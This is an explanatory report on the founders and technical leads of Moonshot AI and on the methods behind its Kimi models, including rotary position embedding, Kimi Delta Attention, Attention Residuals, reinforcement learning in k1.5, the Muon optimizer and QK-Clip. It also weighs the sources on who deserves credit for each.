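# The co-founders and technical leads behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models

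## Who the founders and technical leads are, and how their roles are known

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that makes the Kimi language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Its Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. In *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026), the finance outlet 格隆汇 (Gelonghui) uses registry data to date the company to April 2023 and names Yang Zhilin as its legal representative. Yang is also the chief executive and gets most of the press attention. Besides him, the people with the clearest technical record are the co-founders Zhou Xinyu, Wu Yuxin and Zhang Yutao, and the researcher Su Jianlin. Su devised rotary position embedding, now a standard way to represent word order in language models.

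The chatbot appeared in October 2023. Five months later it could take in two million Chinese characters at once, ten times as many as at launch, according to The Wire China, which profiled the company in September 2025. In May 2026 Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, as Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) reports. The main models since the start of 2025 are these:

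| Model | Released | Open weights | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1.5 | January 2025 | No, technical report only | Reasoning model for text and images |
| K2 | July 2025 | Yes | 1 trillion parameters |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Yes | K2 with long reasoning before it answers |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Yes | Adds vision and groups of agents working in parallel |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Yes | Stronger at coding and long tasks |
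| K3 | 16 July 2026 | Yes, from 27 July | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Yes, from early November | Successor to K3, same size |

The exact release dates for K2.5, K2.6 and K3 come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), and the date for K3.1 Pro comes from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The "no" for k1.5 is an inference from Moonshot AI's public list of projects, which mentions only a technical report for that model but weights or code for several others. The company promised K3's weights by 27 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts their release on 26 July, a difference that time zones could explain.

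### What the models are made of

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. To write, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and K3 has 93 of them.

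Attention is the part of a layer in which tokens use information from one another. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. A high sum means the earlier token matters for the current one. The model then converts the sums into weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of the values. Long inputs take a lot of memory and computation, because the model has to store every earlier key and value and go through them all again for each new token. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which takes less memory and computation.

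A mixture of experts saves computation elsewhere in the layer. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 896 experts, 16 of which work on any one token. As a result, only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, a little under 4%, are active at a time.

The model is first trained to predict text in a very large dataset. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task such as solving a math problem or writing code. A checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

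A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. People outside the company can then run the model on their own machines and train it further, but they do not necessarily get the training data or the training code. Journalists and the company both tend to say "open-source", which can mean more than open weights. The Wire China explains the term as public access to the underlying code, while Moonshot applies it to "post-trained checkpoints", meaning finished parameters, in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

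### The people

Press accounts of Moonshot tend not to distinguish between founding the company, leading a team there, and being an author of a particular result. Su devised one of the most widely used methods in the field, but he is not a founder, and his published title is simply "researcher". The engineers Xu Xinran and He Weiran lead teams but are not founders either. A founder may also be named as an author on a paper whose experiments other people ran.

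**Zhou Xinyu** studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he played guitar in a band called Splay with Yang on drums. He interned in his final year at Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, and joined it full time after graduating in 2015, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Xinyu (周昕宇)* (2026). His job there was to turn research algorithms into products. He is the first author of EAST (2017), a system that finds text in photographs. EAST replaces the separate steps of earlier systems with a single network that decides for each point of the image whether it lies on text and how far away the edges of the surrounding box are. He Weiran was a co-author. ShuffleNet (2018), Zhou's other well-known paper, describes an image-recognition network small enough for phones. It splits the channels of a layer into groups and processes each group separately, which reduces computation,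 then shuffles the channels so that information can pass between groups. At Moonshot he is head of algorithms and, according to Tech Buzz China, owns about 10% of the company.

**Wu Yuxin** also took his first degree in computer science at Tsinghua, then went to Carnegie Mellon University. The fullest account of his career, and of most of the others' careers, is a long article by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), *谁在训练 Kimi K3* ("Who is training Kimi K3", 2026). Wu worked as a research engineer at Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta), where he was a main creator of Detectron2, a free software library for detecting objects in images. Wu and Kaiming He wrote *Group Normalization* (2018), which addressed a problem with batch normalization, the usual method of keeping the numbers inside an image network in a stable range. Batch normalization uses averages over a batch of training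 images, and these become unreliable when memory allows only a few images at a time. Group normalization takes its averages over groups of channels within a single image, so batch size doesn't affect them. Wu also co-authored MoCo, a method for learning from unlabelled images by training a network to match two altered copies of one picture among a large store of other pictures. Leiphone reports that he works on model architecture and training efficiency at Moonshot.

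**Zhang Yutao** took his doctorate at Tsinghua under Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu (now Z.ai), a Moonshot rival. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026) calls him a core developer of AMiner, a search and analysis platform for scientific literature. In 2016 he and Yang started Recurrent AI, which sold language software to businesses, and both left in early 2023 to found Moonshot. In a digest labeled as AI-generated, Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that five Recurrent AI investors filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and Zhang began raising money for the new company before they had the necessary waivers. It says negotiations over equity continue. Zhang's title is chief technology officer. Leiphone reports that in a July 2026 talk he described recent engineering as moving from wording prompts to supplying context,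 and now to the "harness", the software around a model that lets it act and correct its own mistakes.

According to Tech Buzz China's *SU Jianlin (苏剑林)* (2026), **Su Jianlin** earned his bachelor's degree at South China Normal University and his master's at Sun Yat-sen University, not at Tsinghua, and worked from 2019 to 2023 at Zhuiyi Technology, which makes language software. He and his colleagues developed rotary position embedding there, so the credit is theirs and not Moonshot's. He also publishes mathematical derivations on his blog, Scientific Spaces. Tech Buzz China translates his Chinese nickname, 苏神, as "God of Math", but it means something closer to "Su the god".

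Xu Xinran is vice-president of engineering and head of AI infrastructure. He came from Megvii, where he worked on its deep-learning framework, MegEngine. He Weiran, who also worked at Megvii, runs the inference systems, which compute the model's answers for users, and is a core author of the paper on Mooncake, Moonshot's design for those systems.

One online profile of the company says Zhou and Wu both have doctorates from Carnegie Mellon. This is almost certainly wrong for Zhou. Tech Buzz China lists only a bachelor's degree and says he went straight to Megvii, and Leiphone doesn't mention any study abroad. The profile may have confused him with Yang, who does have a Carnegie Mellon doctorate. Wu did study there, but Leiphone names no degree, so it is unconfirmed whether he earned a doctorate.

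### How many founders

The Wire China names four founders, Yang, Zhang Yutao, Zhou and Wu, and says all four were still at the company in September 2025. Caixin Global's digest names only Yang, Zhou and Zhang Yutao. Leiphone says there are five founders, but Yang and the three it profiles, Zhou, Wu and Zhang, make four.

The fifth co-founder may be Zhang Yutong, whose name is easy to confuse with Zhang Yutao's. *Moonshot AI's Founder*, by AI Proem, lists her under "co-founders/ key members", a heading that could include people who were not founders. The list also omits Wu and misspells Zhou's given name, so it is weak evidence. Four founders are well attested, but the fifth in Leiphone's count remains unidentified. Whether there were four or five makes little difference to the technical credits, since both counts include the three co-founders with known technical work.

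### What titles and author lists can prove

The titles overlap. Tech Buzz China and Leiphone call Zhou "head of algorithms", while Caixin Global calls Zhou co-founder "for model training". Tech Buzz China says Zhang oversees "technical architecture and model development", which covers both Zhou's field and Wu's. Readers can roughly infer a person's responsibilities from a title, but not who had an idea, because three people are responsible for much the same thing.

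Leiphone often fills the gap by inferring a person's contribution from their earlier career. It traces Kimi's skill with long documents to Zhang's work on AMiner, and its vision capabilities to Wu's work on MoCo. Both links are plausible, but Leiphone cites no paper or internal account to support either. The article also credits Zhou with explaining K3's mixed attention design in a Reddit question session. Moonshot's founders held those sessions in November 2025 and January 2026, months before K3 came out, so Zhou could only have explained the approach that K3 later adopted, and his explanation doesn't prove that he invented it.

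The order of names in the large model reports doesn't indicate people's roles, so these author lists are weaker evidence than lists where the order is meaningful. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists its authors alphabetically. The K3 report does too, as a reference in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) shows, and one entry in its list is only the initials M. C.

Moonshot's shorter research papers do not list authors alphabetically. Its 2025 paper on Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training, has 28 authors, whose order is preserved in a PrivacyTools copy of the Wikipedia article on Moonshot. Liu Jingyuan is first, Su is second, and the last five are Xu Xinran, Zhang Yutao, Wu, Zhou and Yang. In machine learning, the first authors usually did most of the work, and the last usually supervised it or provided resources. By that convention, the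 list is decent evidence that Su took part in the research and weak evidence that the founders did any hands-on work. *Attention Residuals* (2026), on a method that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, has Su as third author, as cited in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026). According to Tech Buzz China, the first author of *Attention Residuals* was a 17-year-old high-school student, so seniority in the company is a poor guide to who did the research.

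The order of names can also mislead when a paper marks equal contribution. ShuffleNet lists Zhou second, after Zhang Xiangyu, but marks the two as equal contributors, so Zhou has as strong a claim to the work as Zhang. Leiphone's description of Zhou as a core author who wrote it "with his own hands" makes it easy to miss that he shares the credit.

The K3 report has the longest contributor list. Leiphone's writers counted 401 names and noted that the report does not divide the work among them. They also put the company's staff at "300-odd". The article does not explain the difference, but the list may include interns, former employees or outside partners, or the staff figure may be out of date. A name on the list shows that the person contributed to K3, but not whether they designed the attention layers or cleaned data. Leiphone's writers nevertheless connect several of K3's advances to He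 Weiran's team, reasoning that the advances continue the team's earlier work. That guess is reasonable for the team but much weaker for any individual member.

### A flat company

Moonshot's way of working makes it even harder to assign individual credit. Leiphone describes a company without ranks, performance targets or barriers between departments, where employees may challenge the boss at any time and each founder deals directly with 40 to 50 people. The figures do not quite add up, since five founders with 50 people each would reach at most 250 of the 300-odd staff. The description also comes from an admiring article and matches how technology companies like to present themselves. But if it is roughly right, "head of algorithms" is a looser role at Moonshot than it would be at a large corporation.

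The best-known story about this culture is Moonshot's decision in early 2025 to abandon the K1 line of models and put its resources into K2. According to Leiphone, an employee made a radical proposal at a meeting to review past mistakes, and Yang went further by dropping K1 altogether. Caixin Global's digest attributes the decision to outside pressure after the success of DeepSeek, a rival Chinese laboratory, turned investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality. Moonshot also cut its advertising under that pressure, according to the digest. The two accounts are compatible, since the pressure could have prompted the meeting. Leiphone does not name the employee, and neither account mentions Zhou, Wu or Zhang having a part in the decision.

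## Su Jianlin's rotary position embedding and the move away from it

Attention by itself ignores word order, because neither the comparison of queries with keys nor the averaging of values depends on a token's position. "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." contain the same tokens, so a single attention layer computes the same output at the full stop of both. Designers have to supply the order separately. Early transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, added a vector for each position to the vector for each token. Later variants added terms for the distance between two tokens. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and his colleagues published in 2021, instead multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix that depends on the token's position.

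### Rotating queries and keys

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the requirement that the product of a query at position m and a key at position n depend only on the two tokens and the distance m − n. It first solves this for vectors with two coordinates, which can be drawn as arrows with a length and an angle.

When both tokens stand at the same position, the product has to equal what it would be with no position signal at all. Leaving the lengths alone and turning both arrows by the same angle achieves that. The requirement then settles how the angle grows. The step from one position to the next must add the same amount everywhere in the text, so the arrow at position m turns by m times a fixed angle θ. If q and k are written as complex numbers, with k* for k with its angle reversed, the product becomes

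$$\langle q_m, k_n\rangle = \mathrm{Re}\left[\,q\,k^{*}\,e^{i(m-n)\theta}\right]$$

and the positions appear only as a difference. This doesn't prove that rotation is the only answer. Su and colleagues chose constant lengths because it was the straightforward solution.

If the query q and key k are both (1, 0) and θ = 0.5 radians, a query at position 5 turns by 2.5 radians and a key at position 3 turns by 1.5. They end up 1 radian apart, so their dot product is cos(1) ≈ 0.54. At positions 105 and 103 they turn by 52.5 and 51.5 radians, and the dot product is again 0.54. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 1, they are 2 radians apart and the dot product is −0.42.

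A single angle would be ambiguous, because it repeats after every full turn. Real queries and keys have many coordinates, and RoPE splits them into pairs that turn at different speeds. For a vector of d coordinates, the i-th pair uses

$$\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$$

With 128 coordinates, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. The angles are preset, so rotation adds no parameters to train, and it leaves the length of each vector unchanged. Su and colleagues also argued that the product decays as tokens get further apart, which suits language. But their proof covers only an upper bound on the product, so a distant token can still score highly if it matches well.

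RoPE spread far beyond its original use. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) call it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. *Kimi Linear*, the October 2025 paper in which Moonshot moved away from RoPE, still calls it the de facto standard in large language models.

### Where rotation causes trouble

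The slow pairs cause problems in long texts. Training on passages of 4,096 tokens turns the slowest of the 64 pairs by only about 27 degrees. At a distance of 50,000 tokens, it turns most of the way round the circle, reaching angles that never came up in training. *Kimi Linear* attributes RoPE's known difficulty with longer texts to these fixed frequencies, which can make a model overfit to the lengths it was trained on. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* also reports weaker performance from RoPE-based methods at extended lengths. Engineers usually compensate by changing the constant 10,000 or rescaling the angles with a method called YaRN.

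RoPE is also hard to combine with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that Moonshot adopted. Each layer runs attention in many parallel units called heads, and MLA saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token for all of them. It avoids rebuilding the full keys by folding the decompression step into the query. A rotation that changes with distance prevents this, because no single folded matrix is right for every pair of tokens. MLA therefore rotates only a small part of each key. In *The Road to Transformer Upgrades 20. Why is MLA So Good*, a post on his blog, Su counts 512 stored numbers without rotation and 64 with it.

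Su concluded that models need less RoPE than they had been using. In the next post in the *Transformer Upgrade Path* series (read here in an unofficial translation), he argues that partial RoPE works no worse than the full version and perhaps better. One form of it alternates RoPE layers with layers that use no position encoding (NoPE), and he says the NoPE layers could be the majority.

### Kimi Linear and its running memory

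*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed RoPE altogether. The first of its 59 authors is Zhang Yu, a Moonshot researcher who is not the co-founder Zhang Yutao. Su is 28th, and Wu, Zhou and Yang Zhilin are near the end. The eighth author, Songlin Yang, was also first author of the paper on Gated DeltaNet, the method that Kimi Linear refines. A footnote cites Su's blog on how rotations turn absolute positions into relative ones, which shows some influence from him, but the credit for the new attention layer belongs first to Zhang Yu.

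The new layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size table and updates it with each new token instead of storing every past key and value. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that a head with 128-number keys and values keeps 16,384 running sums, and that the work per token is the same at token ten and at token one million. The drawback is that after 128 tokens some keys must overlap, so a query can no longer retrieve one token's value without mixing in parts of others.

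KDA limits the blurring by forgetting and correcting. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) breaks the update for each new token into steps:

1. Multiply each row of the table by its own factor between 0 and 1, so that some rows fade faster than others.
2. Look up what the faded table returns for the new token's key.
3. Subtract that from the token's actual value, which gives the error.
4. Write a fraction β of the error back into the table under the same key.

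The layer then reads the table with the token's query. In one line, with S for the table, α for the list of fading factors and I for the identity matrix, the update and the output o are

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Suppose a table has two rows holding 10 and 4, with fading factors 0.9 and 0.5. The rows fade to 9 and 2. A new token then arrives with key (1, 0), value 5 and β = 0.5. The lookup returns 9, so the error is −4, and the layer adds half of that to the first row, leaving 7 and 2. Plain linear attention would have added 5 to the original 10. Gated DeltaNet makes the same correction as KDA but has only one fading factor for the whole table, so it can't keep one row while clearing another.

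The fading and correcting also carry information about order, so RoPE is no longer needed. *Kimi Linear* puts RoPE and KDA in the same mathematical form, in which a product of matrices, one for each token in between, links an old key to a new query. RoPE uses the same fixed rotation for every matrix, while each of KDA's matrices depends on the text. KDA's different fading rates for different rows serve a similar purpose to RoPE's different turning speeds.

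A fixed-size table can't hold everything in a long document, so Kimi Linear puts one MLA layer after every three KDA layers. The MLA layers can access any earlier token and use NoPE. The 3:1 ratio came from comparing several mixtures by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On held-out text, the 3:1 model scored 5.65, against 5.66 for 1:1, 5.70 for 7:1 and 5.77 for full attention. The difference between 3:1 and 1:1 is negligible, but a 1:1 model needs more computing resources to run.

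### How it compared with full attention

For the main comparison, the team trained models with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used MLA throughout. Two used the KDA mixture, with and without RoPE in their MLA layers. These are some of the scores at a context length of 128,000 tokens:

| Model | RULER | MRCR | RepoQA | LongBench V2 | Frames | Average of all eight tests |
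| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full MLA | 81.3 | 22.6 | 63.0 | 36.1 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| KDA and MLA, with RoPE | 78.8 | 22.0 | 66.5 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
| KDA and MLA, with NoPE | 84.3 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 35.0 | 58.8 | 54.5 |

With RoPE left in, the mixture did slightly worse on average than full attention, so the long-context gain depended on removing RoPE as well as adding KDA. The paper offers the plausible hypothesis that RoPE makes the MLA layers concentrate too much on nearby word order, which helps with short texts but makes it harder to adapt to long ones.

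On short texts, the NoPE mixture scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, against 47.2 for full MLA. The abstract's claim of a sizeable lead "across all evaluated tasks" is too strong. The mixture trailed full MLA on LongBench V2 and Frames, and after fine-tuning it also trailed on LiveBench (45.2 against 45.7) and the coding test EvalPlus (61.0 against 62.6).

The savings are easier to accept because they follow from the design. Only a quarter of the layers store keys and values that grow with the text, which cuts the memory they need by up to 75%. At a million tokens, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.84 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 11.48 for full MLA. Much of that sixfold speed-up comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once. With one request at a time, the speed-up was 2.2 times.

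The team also trained smaller models in five sizes and estimated that full attention needed about 1.16 times as much computation as Kimi Linear to reach the same quality. It had tuned the settings for full attention and reused them for Kimi Linear, so the comparison may understate Kimi Linear's benefit. However, the fitted curve for full attention is slightly steeper, so full attention would overtake Kimi Linear if the curves were extended far enough. The difference in slope is too small to be reliable that far beyond the data, but the fit doesn't support the idea that Kimi Linear's advantage grows with size.

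Moonshot repeated the claim in the founders' Reddit session in November 2025. According to Kimi's recap, KDA with NoPE MLA beat full MLA with RoPE in Moonshot's "apples-to-apples comparison across pretraining and RL". This may be the Reddit explanation that Leiphone credits to Zhou, but the recap attributes it only to "Kimi Team".

### The failed first attempt, and MiniMax's opposite choice

Kimi Linear did not work at first. Nuñez (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*, reports what a team member with the username zxytim said about it in the January 2026 session. The speaker is probably Zhou Xinyu, whose initials match the first three letters of the username. He said the team had rushed to put Kimi Linear into the previous generation of models, but it failed the "scaling ladder" at a certain size and took months of debugging to get working.

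The scaling ladder is Moonshot's practice of testing an idea at successively larger sizes. According to *Inside Kimi Linear*, a secondhand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the team started at about one billion active parameters and required better benchmark results at each step before moving up. "Most ideas that work at small scale won't pass the scaling ladder," zxytim wrote. The summary also mentions that, during training, the team began storing two sets of bias values at higher precision. Neither account identifies the fault that had stopped the first attempt.

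MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had a similar experience but returned to full attention for its M2 model, released days before the Kimi Linear paper. Its MiniMax-01 model of January 2025 had used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, and *Kimi Linear* cites it as an earlier hybrid. MiniMax's researchers said their hybrids had kept up on standard benchmarks in small tests but fell behind on multi-step reasoning at larger sizes. They also found the supporting software immature.

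The two companies agree that small tests of linear attention can mislead. They differ on whether engineers can fix the failures that appear at larger sizes. Moonshot has since shown with K3 that a hybrid can work at 104 billion active parameters, which answers the strongest version of MiniMax's worry. It is still unclear whether K3 would have been better with full attention, because the controlled comparison in *Kimi Linear* stops at 3 billion. Other developers have partly followed Moonshot. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI among those using KDA.

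According to the same paper, KDA's update can't perform a rotation. This matters for state tracking, where a model has to follow something through many changes, such as the order of shuffled objects or a count that starts again after seven. Counting in a cycle can be represented as a rotation, but KDA's standard settings only let it shrink or partly overwrite what it has stored. Siems and colleagues widened the permitted range of the fading factors to [−1, 1] and that of β to [0, 2]. The update can then combine two reflections into a rotation.

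With that change, a single layer can in theory track any finite group of rotations in three dimensions. In tests on shuffling problems, the modified version performed best on longer sequences. In ordinary language modelling, at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it only matched standard KDA, so there is little sign so far that the limit hurts everyday text prediction. The limit also applies to a single layer, whereas a full model stacks many, including MLA layers.

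### Attention across layers

Attention Residuals, which Moonshot published in March 2026, change how information moves up through a model's layers, whereas KDA changes how it moves along the text. Li (2026), in *Meet 17-year-old Nathan Chen, co-author of Kimi's 'impressive' work*, reports that the Attention Residuals paper lists Su, Zhang Yu and Nathan Chen, a high-school student who had joined Moonshot as an intern in November 2025, as equal first authors. Su's equal first authorship is stronger evidence that he did research at Moonshot than his place in the middle of the *Kimi Linear* author list.

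In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. Every earlier layer counts equally, so after 50 layers any one output is just one term among 50. Moonshot's team calls the resulting loss of influence dilution, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. Attention Residuals replace the plain total with a weighted average. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is

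$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_{l-1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\left(q_{l-1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\right)}$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's initial vector and each later $v_i$ is the output of layer i. RMSNorm rescales the outputs to a common size, so a layer doesn't gain weight just by producing large numbers. Each layer has its own query q, a vector learned in training and used for every token. The weights still vary from token to token because q is compared with outputs that vary.

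Keeping every layer's output takes memory, so one version saves memory by adding up the outputs within blocks of layers and choosing among the block totals. Li reports that on the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model, the method reached similar quality with about 20% less training computation and added less than 2% to response time. Raschka, citing the K3 report in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes more modest gains, with small but consistent improvements for about 4% more training cost and 2% more inference cost.

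### K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 combines all of this. Its 24 non-KDA layers use MLA, and Attention Residuals connect the whole stack, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The 3:1 pattern occurs 23 times, followed by one more MLA layer. No layer uses RoPE, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model without any position encoding. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, this is why K3 can extend to a million tokens without adjusting RoPE's frequencies or using YaRN.

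K3 also modifies KDA by setting a minimum for the fading factors, so that each row keeps at least about 0.7% of its contents at each step. This keeps the numbers in a range that graphics chips can process quickly. SGLang's developers, whose software runs such models, compare K3's memory use with that of a hypothetical version that uses MLA in all 93 layers. A million tokens of context would take roughly 105 gigabytes in that version and takes roughly 27 in K3.

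Moonshot reported in its launch announcement that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of K2. That figure also includes the effects of changes to the mixture of experts, training methods and data, so it doesn't measure the effect of KDA or Attention Residuals alone.

K3.1 Pro moves further from full attention. Raschka's notes show that it keeps the KDA layers but replaces the MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A learned selector chooses up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. That is about 0.2% of the positions in a million-token text. The model still has to store the unselected tokens because they remain available at the next step, so the change mainly saves computation.

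## Reinforcement learning, stable training and serving, from k1.5 to K3

### Learning to reason in k1.5

Nine months before *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot published the reinforcement learning method that it later reused for K2. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to match o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. DeepSeek released R1 in the same week as k1.5, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* discusses both models.

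For each problem x, the model writes K attempts, and a checker gives each attempt y a reward r. Training then minimises the following loss, written here as Bai and colleagues give it for K2:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}\right]^2$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of the attempts, the fraction is the model's current probability of writing an attempt divided by its probability before the update, and τ limits how far the model moves. Suppose one of four attempts is correct and earns 1, the others earn 0, and τ is 1. The average is 0.25, so the loss pushes the correct attempt towards being about 2.1 times as likely as before (e to the power 0.75) and each wrong one towards 0.78 times as likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about which attempt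 to prefer, which is a good reason to choose problems of moderate difficulty, as the K2 team did.

Du and colleagues used neither tree search, which explores several continuations of a partial solution and keeps the promising ones, nor a value model, a second network that estimates how promising each partial solution is. Many researchers had expected to need both. Du and colleagues argued that a value model would penalise a wrong step at once, even though the model being trained learns something useful when it makes a mistake and then recovers. Their method rewards the final answer, which allows for mistakes along the way. DeepSeek also used neither component in R1, which makes the choice seem less specific to Moonshot's setup.

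Long reasoning also slows training, because a few very long attempts can hold up a whole batch. Moonshot addressed this with partial rollouts, which limit the number of tokens each attempt gets per training round and save unfinished attempts so the model can continue them in the next round. This let the team train with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

The long-reasoning version scored 77.5 on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, and 96.2 on the easier MATH-500. It reached the 94th percentile on the programming site Codeforces. Du and colleagues then transferred some of this ability to a model that gives short answers. They tried averaging the weights of the long and short models, fine-tuning on the shortest of several correct answers, training on pairs that mark the shorter correct answer as preferred, and running a second round of reinforcement learning with a penalty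 for length. The last method used tokens most efficiently, and the resulting model scored 60.8 on AIME with about 3,300 tokens per answer. Moonshot advertised a lead of up to 550% over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that figure comes from AIME, where GPT-4o scored only 9.3.

The author list, which *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) reproduces in its references, includes Zhou, Wu, Su, Xu Xinran, He Weiran and Yang, but not Zhang Yutao. The list is alphabetical by given name, so it shows who took part but not who devised the loss or partial rollouts.

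### Muon at scale

Individual credit is clearer for Muon. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in 2024 for small networks, so Moonshot did not invent it. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) cites Su's 2024 blog post about it. A copy of the project page for Jordan's *Muon* (2024) links to a post in which Su explains why Moonshot chose it.

At each training step, every weight matrix gets a gradient, a matrix of the same shape that shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. A small example shows the difference, with the overall size of the step left out:

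$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{AdamW's first step}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Muon's}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient G stretches the input (1, 1) by a factor of 9 and the input (1, −1) by a factor of 1. AdamW's step changes the layer's response only to (1, 1), because multiplying the step's matrix by (1, −1) gives zero. Muon's step changes the response to both inputs by the same amount, so the weaker direction also gets trained. Any matrix M factors into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the stretching factors, and Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, whose stretching factors are all 1. Computing this factorization exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton-Schulz iteration. Muon applies this iteration to a running total of recent gradients.

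*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced two changes to Muon for larger models. The first was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and stops them from growing without limit. The second corrected the size of the updates. An orthogonalised matrix has entries of typical size 1/√max(n, m), where n and m are its dimensions, so without this correction a big matrix would barely change. Multiplying by 0.2√max(n, m) brings the typical entry to 0.2 for any shape, close to what AdamW produces.

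*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reports that, with these changes, Muon needed about half of AdamW's computation (51.9%) to reach the same loss. The team then used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Later tests on bigger models also support Muon, but do not necessarily confirm that it halves the computation. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, and that its advantage grew when each training step used more data.

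Su submitted the paper, and the Chinese version, *Muon 在大语言模型训练中的可扩展性研究*, marks Zhou as corresponding author. That ties Zhou to Muon more closely than Wu or Zhang, who are listed beside him but not marked as corresponding authors. The first author, Liu Jingyuan, had left Moonshot by July 2025, according to the K2 contributor list.

### How QK-Clip kept K2 stable

Muon caused problems in larger models. Bai and colleagues trained a model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, and its highest attention scores soon passed 1,000. These scores are the products of queries and keys, and values that high can make the training loss jump or the run fail. The problem appeared more often with Muon than with AdamW. A likely reason is that Muon's updates are about equally large in every direction, including those in which the query and key weights are already large. The scores also grow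 faster than the weights, because doubling both the query and key weights quadruples the score.

The known remedies were unsuitable. Capping the scores does not stop the underlying queries and keys from growing. Rescaling every query and key to a standard size requires the full keys, which multi-head latent attention (MLA) avoids building during text generation.

QK-Clip shrinks the weights instead. After each update, it looks at the highest score that each attention head produced in the batch. If this exceeds a limit τ (a different τ from the one in the reinforcement learning loss), it computes

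$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}$$

and multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. With a highest score of 400 and a limit of 100, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights shrink by half and the same inputs now give a score of 100. Heads below the limit stay as they are. K2 needs one exception, because all the heads in a layer share the part of the key that carries rotary position embedding. Shrinking this part would disturb the other heads, so QK-Clip leaves it alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full 0.25.

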